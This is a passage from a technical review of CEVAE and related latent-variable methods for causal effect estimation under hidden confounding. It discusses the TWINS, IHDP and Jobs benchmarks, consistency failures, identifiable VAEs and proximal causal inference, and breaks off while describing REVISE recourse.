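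A neural model with a 20-dimensional z makes much weaker assumptions about the confounder's form. Louizos and colleagues intend it for data with many proxies, which together contain a lot of information about the confounder but no simple formula for extracting it. They acknowledge that little theory explains when a VAE recovers the true model, and that training may stop at a poor solution even if the networks could represent the right one. They expect the strong practical record of neural networks to make up for these drawbacks, citing the success of VAEs with images, three-dimensional shapes and time series. They leave selection bias, which arises when the records cover an unrepresentative set of people, to future work.

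The argument about unknown categories is good, but the practical record is weaker support than it seems. An image model succeeds if its images are realistic, whatever its hidden variable represents, but an estimate of a treatment effect is right only if the hidden variable is correctly related to the treatment and the outcome. A model can reproduce the data perfectly without this, as in the hospital example. Flexibility may even make the problem worse, since a model that assumes less can fit the same records in more ways. Tests in which researchers know the true effect are more relevant evidence. In those that Louizos and colleagues ran, CEVAE's estimates held up better than its competitors' as the proxies became noisier.

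## The TWINS data and CEVAE's benchmark results

Treatment effect estimates cannot be checked against unseen records the way ordinary predictions can, because only one of each person's two outcomes is recorded. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026, *Causal Foundation Models*). Most researchers get around it by keeping real people's features and simulating their outcomes. They know the true effect only because they wrote the equations that generated the outcomes.

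Twin data allow a benchmark to use real outcomes. If two twins are alike in everything except the treatment, one twin's outcome can stand in for what would have happened to the other under the first twin's treatment.

### From birth weight to a benchmark

The idea comes from an economics paper, *The Costs of Low Birth Weight*, in which Almond, Chay and Lee (2005) compared the heavier and lighter babies of all twin pairs born in the United States. They wanted to know how much low birth weight itself harms babies, since mothers of small babies may also differ in genes, income or habits. Comparing twins holds the mother's age, education and smoking constant. In the 2004 working paper, Almond and colleagues report that across all babies in the twin sample, an extra 650 grams or so (one standard deviation) was associated with a fall in infant mortality of 0.41 standard deviations. Within pairs,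 leaving out those affected by a congenital anomaly, the fall was at most 0.03 standard deviations.

Louizos and colleagues made TWINS from twin births between 1989 and 1991, keeping only same-sex pairs. Because just 3.5% of the babies died in their first year, they also required both twins to weigh less than 2 kg, which left 11,984 pairs with a much higher death rate. The treatment t is being the heavier twin, and the outcome y is death within a year. The death rate was 18.9% for the lighter twins and 16.4% for the heavier twins, so the ATE is −2.5 percentage points. Each pair has 46 covariates, including the parents' education, the mother's race and marital status, diabetes, smoking, the quality of care and the length of the pregnancy.

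### Hiding one twin

With both outcomes on record there is nothing to estimate, so Louizos and colleagues hide one twin of each pair from the method under test. Choosing at random would imitate a randomised trial. To imitate an observational study with a hidden confounder, they let the length of the pregnancy influence the choice:

P(t = 1 | x, z) = σ(w_o·x + w_h·(z/10 − 0.1))

Here t = 1 means that the heavier twin stays visible, and σ is again the logistic function. The hidden confounder z is GESTAT10, which sorts pregnancies by length into ten bands numbered 0 (under 20 weeks), 1 (20 to 27 weeks) and so on up to 9. Its weight w_h is a random draw close to 5. The other 45 covariates, x, have small random weights w_o centred on zero.

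If the combined effect of those 45 covariates is zero and w_h is exactly 5, the heavier twin stays visible in 38% of pairs in band 0, 50% in band 1, 88% in band 5 and 98% in band 9. Most of the visible heavier twins therefore come from long pregnancies, and a large share of the visible lighter twins come from short ones. Babies born very early die more often whether they are the heavier or the lighter twin, so the raw comparison of death rates exaggerates the benefit of being heavier.

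A made-up population illustrates the size of the confounding bias. Suppose half the pairs are in band 2, where 40% of lighter twins die, and half are in band 6, where 8% do. Suppose also that being heavier lowers the risk of death by 2.5 percentage points in both bands. Under the formula, the heavier twin is visible in 62% of band 2 pairs and 92% of band 6 pairs. Among visible babies, 18.4% of the heavier twins and 34.6% of the lighter twins die. The raw difference is about −16 points, more than six times the true effect.

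### Thirty noisy bits

The method under test receives 30 synthetic proxies in place of GESTAT10. Louizos and colleagues encode the band as ten bits, with a 1 only for the correct band, and use three copies of these bits. They then flip each of the 30 bits independently with a fixed probability, which they vary from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.5 the bits are completely random, so the proxies carry no information about the pregnancy.

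The three copies provide three independent views of the hidden variable, which can be enough to recover it. A majority vote across the copies shows how quickly that information is lost.

| Flip rate | Chance that at least two copies mark the correct band | Average number of wrong bands that at least two copies mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 65% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.5 |

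At a flip rate of 0.2, the vote usually marks the correct band but also marks almost one wrong band on average. A good method has to use all the bits jointly, along with the other covariates.

The design favours CEVAE because a random number generator made the proxies' errors, so they are independent, whereas two proxies in a hospital file, such as postcode and job title, may well share errors. However, TWINS doesn't fit CEVAE's graph exactly. The graph has no arrow from the recorded features to the outcome, but the covariates include the baby's sex, and boys die more often.

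### Results on TWINS

Louizos and colleagues used two tasks to compare CEVAE with a single logistic regression, two separate regressions for the heavier and lighter twins, and TARnet, the source of CEVAE's split outcome networks.

In one test on the TWINS data, the methods predicted whether the hidden twin died. They were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a baby who died than to one who survived. At low flip rates all the methods did about equally well, probably because the length of the pregnancy is so informative; six of the single regression's ten most predictive features were noisy bits encoding it. As the flip rate rose, the three rivals got worse at a similar pace, while CEVAE's score fell much less. Even a CEVAE without hidden layers did much better than its closest equivalent, the two-regression method, probably because it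 could infer a cleaner version of the confounder before predicting.

This task is a weaker test of causal effect estimation than it seems. Being the heavier twin changes the risk of death by only 2.5 percentage points, so a method that ignored the treatment and only predicted which pairs were at high risk could still score well.

The other task, estimating the ATE, is the more direct test. At low flip rates, CEVAE did slightly worse than the other methods, and noticeably worse without hidden layers. As noise increased, its performance degraded far less than theirs, and its error stayed quite low even at a flip rate of 0.5.

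That last result needs an explanation, since no method can learn from random noise. Louizos and colleagues point out that other covariates may act as proxies, such as incompetent cervix, a condition that raises the risk of early birth. This is plausible, but the competing methods had the same covariates. CEVAE may have made better use of them, or its estimate may have drifted towards zero as the proxies became useless. A method that always estimated no effect would be wrong by only 2.5 percentage points on TWINS, so a small error there is weak evidence that a model has found the confounder. Measuring error relative to the size of the effect, or using a version of the data with a larger effect, would be a harder test.

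### The toy mixture

A second experiment with a hidden confounder used data that Louizos and colleagues simulated from start to finish. The confounder z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only proxy, x, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 if z = 0, and mean 1 and standard deviation 5 if z = 1, so the two groups overlap heavily. Treatment goes to 75% of people with z = 1 and 25% of the others, and the outcome follows

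P(y = 1) = σ(3·(z + 2·(2t − 1)))

The two regressions and TARnet adjusted for x directly, and their error in the ATE did not shrink as the sample grew from 1,000 to 30,000. CEVAE's error was significantly lower. A version with a binary latent variable, which is close to the true model, did well even on small samples, while one with five continuous latent dimensions needed more data.

This is what we would expect from Pearl's argument about proxies, but there was little bias to remove, since the equations give a true effect of 97.4 percentage points and the raw comparison gives 98.6. The experiment also suits CEVAE, which assumes by default that a numerical feature follows a bell curve for each value of z.

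### IHDP and Jobs

Louizos and colleagues compared CEVAE with more methods on two older benchmarks, though neither requires proxies. IHDP comes from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of specialist home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. The statistician Jennifer Hill removed the treated children with non-white mothers, so that the remaining 139 treated and 608 untreated children were no longer comparable, and simulated their test scores. The 25 recorded covariates include every confounder.

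The Jobs data come from the economist Robert LaLonde's study of job training. They combine 297 trained and 425 untrained people from a randomised trial with 2,490 people from a survey. The trial supplies the true average effect of training on those who received it (the ATT).

The table shows results on people who were not in the training data, and lower is better throughout. The CATE error is the typical gap between the estimated and true effect for a child. Policy risk is the share of people who would be out of work if only those predicted to benefit from job training received it.

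| Method | IHDP: CATE error | IHDP: ATE error | Jobs: policy risk | Jobs: ATT error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regression | 5.8 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two regressions | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| BART (a sum of many small decision trees) | 2.3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Causal forest | 3.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Balancing neural network | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| CFRW (TARnet with a balancing term) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
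| CEVAE | 2.6 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Louizos and colleagues call CEVAE's performance on IHDP decent and comparable to the balancing neural network's, but it is no better than that of two linear regressions, and its CATE error is more than three times CFRW's. On Jobs, CEVAE has the best estimate of the average effect by a clear margin, but its policy risk is among the worst, so it would be a poor way to decide whom to train. Neither benchmark tests how CEVAE handles hidden confounders, so these scores don't count against that part of the method. They suggest, though, that its advantage depends on a hidden confounder being present.

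### What TWINS can test

Nobody can assign a baby to be the heavier twin, so the −2.5 points are not the effect of any policy. Stith and colleagues list two conditions that potential outcomes must satisfy, and birth weight fits neither well. The treatment should have no hidden versions, but a twin counts as "heavier" whether the gap is 20 grams or 500. One person's treatment should not affect another's outcome, but twins share a womb and compete for the same nutrients.

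The twins may not be perfect substitutes for each other either. Almond and colleagues could not tell identical twins from fraternal ones, whose genes differ, and found that congenital defects were more common in the lighter twin. Some lighter twins therefore die of a defect that also kept them small. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026), which adapts the data to study survival times, says that treating twins as perfect counterfactuals is at best an approximation.

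These objections matter less for a benchmark than they would for a medical study, because a method only has to recover the difference between two recorded death rates from half the records. A greater limitation of TWINS is that Louizos and colleagues created both the confounding and the proxies artificially. The link between short pregnancies and infant deaths is real, and so are the other covariates. But we can't tell from TWINS whether the proxies in an actual hospital file carry enough information about a confounder, or whether CEVAE's graph fits that file.

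TWINS also gives only a crude measure of effects on particular groups. Each pair shows only whether each twin died, so the difference between them is −1, 0 or 1, and the underlying risks are unknown. *Deep End-to-end Causal Inference* (2022) therefore checks conditional effects only for groups defined by discrete features, where it can average over many pairs. *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2021) calls the signal relatively weak and noisy, because only pairs with opposite outcomes show an effect, and sets aside half of all pairs for testing.

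That paper's version of the data has 11,400 pairs and 39 covariates, with death rates of 17.7% and 16.1%, so its true effect is −1.6 points. Other versions differ more. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses 8,244 samples and 50 covariates. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) uses 5,271 samples and assigns treatment using only recorded covariates, which removes the hidden confounder. Scores on "Twins" are therefore often not comparable between papers.

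### How researchers judge these benchmarks now

The most detailed criticism concerns IHDP. Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, asked why TARnet had a CATE error of 0.88 on it and a causal forest 3.8. Much of the answer lies in the simulated test scores. An untreated child's expected score is an exponential function of the covariates, and a treated child's is a linear one:

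μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)·β)
μ₁(x) = x·β − ω

Here β holds randomly drawn weights, A is a fixed offset, and ω sets the average effect on treated children to 4. Forests predict by averaging over similar children, so they do badly where the exponential is steepest. The random weights also make the simulated datasets vary widely. Across 100 of them, the standard deviation of the true effect ranged from 0.04 to 51.51, and the few extreme datasets dominate the average score. When Curth and colleagues replaced μ₁ with μ₀ + μ₁, which makes the effect linear, the causal forest performed best throughout.

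CEVAE's rank on IHDP therefore depends partly on Hill's equations. Another weakness of the benchmark is that a group of treated children is missing. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes the lack of overlap between treated and untreated children as a known limitation that can make methods relying on the probability of treatment unstable.

Curth and colleagues are less critical of TWINS, the only benchmark in use that they knew of with both outcomes on record. They note that it represents a single scenario that researchers can't adjust, and they suggest pairing such data with a range of simulations. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend simulation more strongly, which they consider essential because real counterfactual outcomes can't be observed. They object to how researchers use it, often with equations that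 suit their own method. They also tested RealCause, a tool that trains a generative model on real data to produce more realistic benchmarks. Its average effect on IHDP was off by 0.17 in the run that its creators reported, but by 0.95 on average across 100 versions of the data, and by 9.45 in the worst.

Researchers still use IHDP despite these problems. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* and *B-SLIM*, both from November 2026, test on it, though *B-SLIM* refers readers to Curth and colleagues for the problems.

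Causal inference methods as a whole look weaker in tests based on real experiments. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) ran 16 methods on 43,200 samples drawn from 12 datasets. In 62% of cases, the estimated effects were further from the truth than a prediction of zero effect for everyone. It would be useful to report that baseline with any result on TWINS.

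In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) take randomised trials and use each method to estimate the treatment's effect on something measured before the trial began, such as earnings in the previous year. The true effect must be zero, so any other estimate is an error, and no simulation is needed. To test how methods handle hidden confounders, they simulate one population and give each method several views of it, including one with the confounder visible and one with only its proxies. Differences in a method's score then come from what it could observe, not from a change of data. No pretrained causal model they tested was best in every view.

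TWINS is also still used to study hidden confounding. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) keeps the 11,984 pairs and hides pregnancy length, but generates new proxies and a new treatment rule. This rule keeps every pair's chance of treatment between 10% and 90%, whereas the original formula can raise it to 98%. The researchers fixed their method before generating the ten TWINS datasets they report, so they could not have tuned it to those datasets.

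## When CEVAE recovers the true effect and when it does not

The TWINS results show CEVAE's error at one dataset size, but not whether that error would disappear with more data. Severi Rissanen and Pekka Marttinen studied this in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, which separates three questions that are easy to confuse.

An effect is causally identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine its value, whichever method a researcher uses. The effect in the hospital example is not identifiable from one proxy of unknown accuracy, but it becomes identifiable with a second, independent proxy.

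A model is identifiable if all the parameter settings that fit the data best give the same effect. Otherwise, two training runs can fit the data equally well but give different effect estimates, even when the effect itself is identifiable.

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true effect as the number of records grows. A model that always gives the same estimate can still be inconsistent, for example if it assumes the confounder has a bell-shaped distribution when the real one has only two values.

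Rissanen and Marttinen do not require CEVAE's latent variable to match the real confounder, which they consider strictly impossible to guarantee for a VAE. They only check the effect that comes out. Their error measure, the average interventional distance (AID), compares whole outcome distributions:

AID = Σₜ p(t) · Σ_y |p̂(y | do(t)) − p(y | do(t))|

p̂ is the estimate and p the truth, and integrals replace the sums for continuous variables. The AID is 0 for a perfect estimate and at most 2. It measures errors that cancel out in the ATE. In the earlier example, the estimated recovery rate was 32% instead of 50% both with and without the drug, so the error in the ATE is zero, but the AID is |0.32 − 0.50| + |0.68 − 0.50| = 0.36.

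### Data that match the model

The simplest test uses data in which every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus bell-curve noise:

x₁ = c₁·z + noise
x₂ = c₂·z + noise
t = cₜ·z + noise
y = c_z·z + c·t + noise

The treatment t is a number, such as a dose, and the effect is c, the change in y for each extra unit of t. Kuroki and Pearl had already shown that two proxies identify it. In terms of variances and covariances,

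c = [Cov(t, y)·Cov(x₁, x₂) − Cov(x₂, y)·Cov(x₁, t)] / [Var(t)·Cov(x₁, x₂) − Cov(x₁, t)·Cov(x₂, t)]

In one of the paper's settings, c₁ = c₂ = 1, cₜ = 0.5, c_z = 0.6 and the true effect is c = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 in each proxy and 1 in the treatment and the outcome. The formula gives (1.55 × 1 − 1.1 × 0.5) / (1.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, which matches the true effect. Regressing y on t alone gives 1.24, and adding the two proxies to the regression gives 1.17.

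A CEVAE with one latent dimension and linear functions in place of neural networks has exactly the form of these equations. Rissanen and Marttinen prove that it finds the correct effect if training reaches the global optimum with unlimited data. Its encoder can represent the exact distribution of z given the records, so the model with the best ELBO also makes the data most probable. That model reproduces all the observed covariances, and the formula gives only one effect for those covariances.

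No such proof covers the full CEVAE, which in these experiments had three-layer networks and ten latent dimensions. Its estimates still approached the truth as the sample grew, though they were usually a little less accurate than those of the linear version. Four more sets of randomly drawn coefficients gave the same pattern. So flexible networks alone don't make the estimates inconsistent.

### A spare latent dimension

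An unnecessary latent dimension is more dangerous. Suppose a linear CEVAE has a second dimension, z₂, that feeds into the treatment with weight b and into the outcome with weight d, but into neither proxy. The model then contains a second hidden confounder for which there are no proxies. In the setting above, it can still reproduce every variance and covariance if its effect is 1 − b·d:

| Weight of z₂ on treatment, b | Weight of z₂ on outcome, d | Weight of z on outcome | Effect of treatment |
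|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.475 | 1.25 |

All three rows make the data equally probable, so more records would not help to choose between them.

Rissanen and Marttinen reached a solution of this kind by setting the starting weights of a two-dimensional linear CEVAE by hand. The trained model gave a wrong effect, but its ELBO was indistinguishable from that of a correct run. This happened only rarely from random starting weights, and never with the full CEVAE. They attribute the rarity of the failure to posterior collapse, the tendency of VAEs to leave some latent dimensions at the prior, where they carry no information. After training on samples of 20,000 records, each of their ten full models used only one of its ten latent dimensions.

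Posterior collapse protects the effect estimate in Rissanen and Marttinen's experiment with a ten-dimensional linear CEVAE. When they discouraged collapse by starting with a weak KL penalty and strengthening it during training, 20 runs settled on scattered, wrong effects, although their training loss was as low as that of a one-dimensional model that got the effect right. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), by contrast, links collapse to the failure of deep generative models to identify their latent variables. It is uncomfortable that CEVAE's success depends on an accident of training that VAE researchers usually try to prevent.

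### A confounder with two values

The next experiment replaced the bell-shaped confounder with a binary one, z, with two binary proxies. In the main dataset, 16% of people with z = 1 got the treatment, compared with 71% of people with z = 0, and people with z = 1 were also less likely to have the outcome. The treatment lowers the chance of the outcome from 35% to 18%. But the outcome occurs in 26% of untreated people and 29% of treated people, so comparing the two groups directly gives an effect with the wrong sign.

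The effect is identifiable here, and the exact method of Miao and colleagues came closer to it as the sample grew. CEVAE gave reasonable estimates but did not converge to the truth. The same pattern held on the four other datasets, with one possible exception, where the confounding was so weak that the raw figures were almost right (47.3% instead of 46.8% without treatment, and 13.6% instead of 13.8% with it).

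A likely reason is that two binary proxies carry too little information for a continuous z. They are enough if the confounder is binary, but CEVAE doesn't assume that it is.

A CEVAE with a binary latent variable did very well on the main dataset, but on some of the others, training got stuck at poor solutions. This fix therefore works only some of the time, and it requires knowing how many values the confounder has, which CEVAE was meant to make unnecessary.

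### Proxies that dominate the training

The remaining simulations keep the linear equations but make the proxies harder to model. In one, Rissanen and Marttinen added a third proxy that was pure noise with a standard deviation of 20, compared with 0.5 and 0.7 for the noise in the useful ones. They then rotated the three proxies to spread the noise across the recorded values. A CEVAE with one latent dimension got the effect wrong, presumably because it used that dimension to describe the noise, but a CEVAE with two got it right. The number of latent dimensions a model needs therefore depends on the noise in the proxies as well as on the confounder.

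Duplicate proxies cause a subtler problem. A hospital file might contain both a postcode and a district, which carry nearly the same information. Suppose the encoder stores a proxy in z with a small standard deviation s, and the decoder reproduces it just as precisely. The reconstruction term and the KL penalty then both rise by about −log s and cancel. If the file contains the proxy twice, the reconstruction term rises by another −log s but the KL penalty doesn't, so the ELBO grows without limit as s shrinks.

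Rissanen and Marttinen prove that a CEVAE with two latent dimensions can reach an infinite ELBO in this way when each of the two proxies has an exact copy. Its latent variable then simply records the proxies, and its estimate is the biased one from adjusting for them directly. They also tested slightly imperfect copies, using the setting with a true effect of 1, and varied the weight of the proxy terms in the training objective:

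| Weight on the proxy terms | Estimated effect | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard CEVAE) | about 1.17 | adjusting for the proxies directly |
| 0.5 | about 1 | the true effect |
| 0 | about 1.24 | no adjustment at all |

A weight of one half works because each pair of copies then counts once. Lower weights made the estimate wrong again. The researchers could choose one half because they had made the copies themselves, but nobody knows how much redundancy a real file with 50 correlated features contains.

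### Tests closer to real data

To see whether this happens with realistic proxies, Rissanen and Marttinen treated one of the 25 recorded features of the children in IHDP as the hidden confounder. They trained a generative model on the features to draw larger samples, and simulated an outcome with a treatment effect of exactly 1. As the sample grew, CEVAE's estimates of the treated outcome converged to the value from direct adjustment. Reducing the weight on the proxies made some estimates about right, but no single weight did so consistently.

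Another test used noisy images of handwritten digits as proxies, plus one ordinary numerical proxy. Without reweighting, the estimates were still fluctuating after 500 passes through the data. Weights of 0.1 and 0.01 on the images did not recover the true effect. A weight of 0.05 recovered it almost exactly, but choosing that weight required knowing the true effect.

On TWINS, they flipped 20% of the proxy bits and resampled the original pairs to create datasets of up to 50,000 pairs. The errors in the ATE were roughly as large as those Louizos and colleagues had reported, but they did not shrink steadily with more data. Ten training runs on the same dataset gave different effect estimates, both with 10,000 pairs and with 50,000. Choosing the run with the lowest training loss did not help, since some runs with slightly lower losses gave worse estimates than many runs with higher losses.

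In the original TWINS experiment, CEVAE's average error may well be smaller than that of regression when the proxies are noisy, as reported. But a hospital that trains CEVAE once on its own records gets only one estimate from the range that training could produce, and the training score does not show where in that range it falls.

Rissanen and Marttinen describe their negative results as counterexamples and do not claim that CEVAE must fail on every dataset. They tested only CEVAE, though they expect related models to have similar problems.

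### Benchmarks with a different causal graph

In the original IHDP benchmark, the recorded features X are the confounders, with arrows to both the treatment and the outcome. Rissanen and Marttinen point out that CEVAE assumes a different graph, and suspect that the mixture of benchmarks in the original CEVAE paper confused some readers. Jobs belongs in the same group as IHDP, because researchers use it to compare methods that adjust for the recorded features directly.

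The same records can imply different effects under the two graphs. If living in a prosperous area caused treatment and recovery, and there were no other confounder, the hospital's records would imply an effect of 0.276. If the area only reflects wealth, the effect is 0.10. A CEVAE whose latent variable has become a copy of the proxies would be right only in the first case.

### Latent-variable models with guarantees

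Several groups have tried to keep the neural latent variable and add a guarantee. Wu and Fukumizu (2021), in *β-Intact-VAE*, warn that without identification a model can "fail silently", fitting the data perfectly while its estimate converges to the wrong value. Their model builds on the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. CEVAE uses the same prior for everyone, but here the prior for z depends on a person's recorded features x and treatment t:

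z ~ N(hₜ(x), kₜ(x)), y = fₜ(z) + noise

If fₜ is smooth and never maps two values of z to the same outcome, and the prior varies enough with x, then any two versions of the model that fit the data equally well have the same z up to a shift and a change of scale. The outcome function undoes both, so neither changes the predicted outcomes.

The guarantee assumes that treatment is as good as random among people with the same features x, which rules out hidden confounders. It addresses limited overlap instead, where everyone with certain features gets the treatment or nobody does. The latent variable represents a prognostic score, a summary of the features that is enough to predict the outcome. Two patients with different features can have the same score, so an untreated patient can stand in for a treated one who has no untreated counterpart with the same features. *Towards Principled Causal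 Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* also proves its results under the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. Its method did well in tests that included them, but CEVAE already had that kind of evidence.

Later work applies the iVAE to hidden variables more directly. *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (2025) uses it to recover hidden confounders when estimating effects that take a long time to appear. *Causal Effect Estimation using identifiable Variational AutoEncoder with Latent Confounders* (2024) deals with proxies that the treatment has changed, such as a blood test taken after the drug. CEVAE's graph has no arrow from treatment to proxies, and in simulations with such proxies its error in the ATE ranged from 1.15 to 2.98. The new method had the smallest errors of the methods compared.

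Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, in *Targeted VAE*, borrow a correction from statistics called targeted learning. They divide the latent variable into parts that affect only the treatment, only the outcome, both, or neither. A regulariser then adjusts the predicted chance of the outcome, Q₀, using the predicted chance of treatment, g:

logit Q₁ = logit Q₀ + ε·H, where H = 1/g for treated people and −1/(1 − g) for untreated people

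The number ε is fitted to the data, and it is zero when the original prediction needs no correction. In ordinary targeted learning, the estimated effect is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the treatment model is right.

However, both models depend on z, which Vowels and colleagues assume captures all the confounders. Suppose that in the hospital z has become a copy of the patient's area. The predicted chances of treatment (65% and 35%) and the predicted recovery rates are then exactly right for each area, so ε is zero. The estimate stays at 0.276 because targeting corrects errors in how the models use z, but not errors in z itself. The researchers accept that optimisation problems may affect identifiability and that further work has to establish how reliable such methods are.

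Deshpande, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multi-Modal Structural Equations For Causal Effect Estimation With Unstructured Proxies*, extend CEVAE to images and text. Each type of proxy gets its own networks, so the model can handle patients for whom some types are missing. They prove identifiability only when all the equations are linear, so the proof does not cover the neural networks they use. The confounder can have several dimensions, but the proof requires three sets of proxies that are independent given the confounder, each with information about every one of its dimensions. Nobody can check that last condition without outside information.

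In one of their simulations with 10,000 records, the new model's error in the ATE was 0.030, compared with 0.075 for CEVAE. The simulated outcome is 1 exactly when the treatment and the confounder differ, and the probabilities are symmetrical, so the true ATE and the raw difference between treated and untreated people are both zero. The result suggests the new model is more stable than CEVAE, but it can't show that either model removes confounding.

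### Proximal causal inference

Another response is to stop trying to estimate the latent variable. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui (2020) start from the view that recorded features are at best proxies of the real confounders. Proximal causal inference uses two kinds of proxy. A treatment proxy may influence the treatment but does not affect the outcome, while an outcome proxy may influence the outcome but is not affected by the treatment.

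In the hospital, a patient's area can be the treatment proxy and a professional job the outcome proxy. The method looks for a bridge function h, which assigns a number to each job type and treatment so that, in every area,

E[Y | t, area] = E[h(job, t) | t, area]

The earlier job shares and recovery rates of treated patients give two equations, one for prosperous areas and one for the others:

0.669·h(1) + 0.331·h(0) = 0.762
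0.471·h(1) + 0.529·h(0) = 0.514

The solution is approximately h(1) = 1.175 and h(0) = −0.075. These can't be recovery rates, since one is above 1 and the other below 0. They exaggerate the difference between the job types just enough to correct for job type being an imperfect sign of wealth. Among well-off patients, 70% of whom have professional jobs, h averages 0.8, which is their true recovery rate on the drug. Among the other patients it averages 0.3, which is also their true rate.

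Half of all patients have professional jobs, so the recovery rate if everyone got the drug is 0.5 × 1.175 − 0.5 × 0.075 = 55%. This matches the rate from mixing the two treated groups. The hospital doesn't have to estimate anyone's wealth, so there is no latent variable model to misspecify.

A second method, described in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026), uses a treatment bridge, which assigns a weight to each value of the treatment proxy. In the hospital, the weights for treated patients are 0.444 in prosperous areas and 4.889 elsewhere. Multiplying each weight by the number of treated patients who recovered in those areas and adding the results gives 2,475 × 0.444 + 900 × 4.889 ≈ 5,500 out of 10,000, or 55% again. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) compares these weights to the inverse-probability weights that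 statisticians use when they have measured every confounder. Estimators that combine the two bridges, such as the one in *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026), need only one of them to be right.

Meng, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge*, set out what the method assumes:

- Given the hidden confounder, treatment is as good as random.
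- Given the confounder, the outcome proxy is unrelated to the treatment.
- Given the confounder and the treatment, the treatment proxy is unrelated to the outcome and to the outcome proxy.
- The proxies are complete, meaning that any variation in the confounder shows up in them.

In the hospital example, completeness is the condition given earlier, that the job shares differ between areas. In general, nobody can check completeness, because the number of values the confounder takes is unknown. The role of each proxy also has to be decided using information from outside the data. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* describes this choice as most credible when timing, study design or scientific knowledge supports it. If professional jobs came with better health insurance and doctors took that into account when prescribing, the job would no longer qualify as an outcome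 proxy.

Weak proxies magnify chance errors here, as they do in effect restoration. If jobs matched wealth only 52% of the time instead of 70%, chance errors in the recovery rates would affect h ten times as much.

Meng and colleagues also show how the error depends on the quality of the outcome proxy. Let U be the confounder, Z the treatment proxy and W the outcome proxy. If U is never larger than R, and the expected outcome changes by at most C for each unit of U, then some bridge function misses the required equation by no more than

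C·R·√(2·I(U; Z | W, t))

on average. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z still reveals about U once W and the treatment t are known. If W were a perfect measurement of U, it would be zero. Meng and colleagues then train the bridge together with an autoencoder, so that the treatment and its proxy also help to shape the latent variable. They do not claim that this variable represents the true confounder, because the estimate comes from the bridge. This seems a sensible division of labour, with the neural network making better use of limited data and the assumptions about the proxies supplying the guarantee.

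### Where latent-variable estimation stands

*Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (May 2026) keeps a latent variable but does not assign roles to the proxies. It estimates the hidden categories by tensor decomposition, which splits the joint distribution of three proxies, independent within each category, into one component per category. Unlike CEVAE's variational training, this method is proven to find the right solution and has error bounds for finite samples. On birth data, it found three hidden groups that matched socio-economic classes, then estimated the effect of smoking in pregnancy on birth weight. The algorithm assumes particular forms for the treatment and outcome equations, and the paper leaves removing that assumption to future work.

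Researchers who still use variational autoencoders now tend to claim less. *Balanced Twins* (2026), which estimates effects in time series and is unrelated to the birth data, infers a latent variable from each unit's history before treatment. It proves that, if past outcomes are informative enough, this variable captures the part of the hidden confounder that matters for who gets treated, but it explicitly does not claim to identify the confounder exactly. *GeoACE* (2026) similarly says that the validity of CEVAE and related methods depends on the quality of the proxies, the assumptions about how the data were generated, and stable optimisation.

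Pretrained models, which learn from many simulated datasets and then estimate effects on a new one without further training, do not remove these conditions. *GeoACE* notes that they still assume no hidden confounders and need overlap between treated and untreated people. Jung and colleagues compared pretrained models in settings that included one with a treatment proxy and an outcome proxy. They also built a modular alternative, in which TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables, estimates the quantities in an explicit identification formula such as the bridge equation. This alternative was competitive with the pretrained causal models and beat several of them.

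The proxies in that benchmark satisfy the proximal assumptions by construction, and the hidden confounder shifts everyone's outcome without changing anyone's treatment effect. A known formula is hard to outperform under those conditions. A hospital that wanted to apply the formula using postcodes and job titles as proxies would first have to argue that they satisfy the proximal assumptions.

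## Recourse computed through CEVAE on TWINS

CEVAE predicts a treatment's effect on an outcome but gives no advice about a person's other features. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) tries to obtain such advice with a modified version of REVISE, its method for finding recourse for ordinary classifiers. The modified version searches through a CEVAE trained on the TWINS data.

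### Searching among plausible people

The nearest approved feature vector can describe someone who could hardly exist, such as a person with a very high income and almost no savings. Joshi and colleagues therefore look for the nearest approved vector among those that are common enough in the population:

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approved and p(x′) > γ

Here c is a distance, f is the lender's model, p(x′) is the probability of the features x′, and γ is the lowest probability they accept. Because p(x′) is hard to compute, they train a variational autoencoder on the same records as the lender's model and search over its latent variable z:

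1. The encoder turns the applicant's features x into a starting value of z.
2. The decoder turns z back into features, G(z), and the lender's model scores them.
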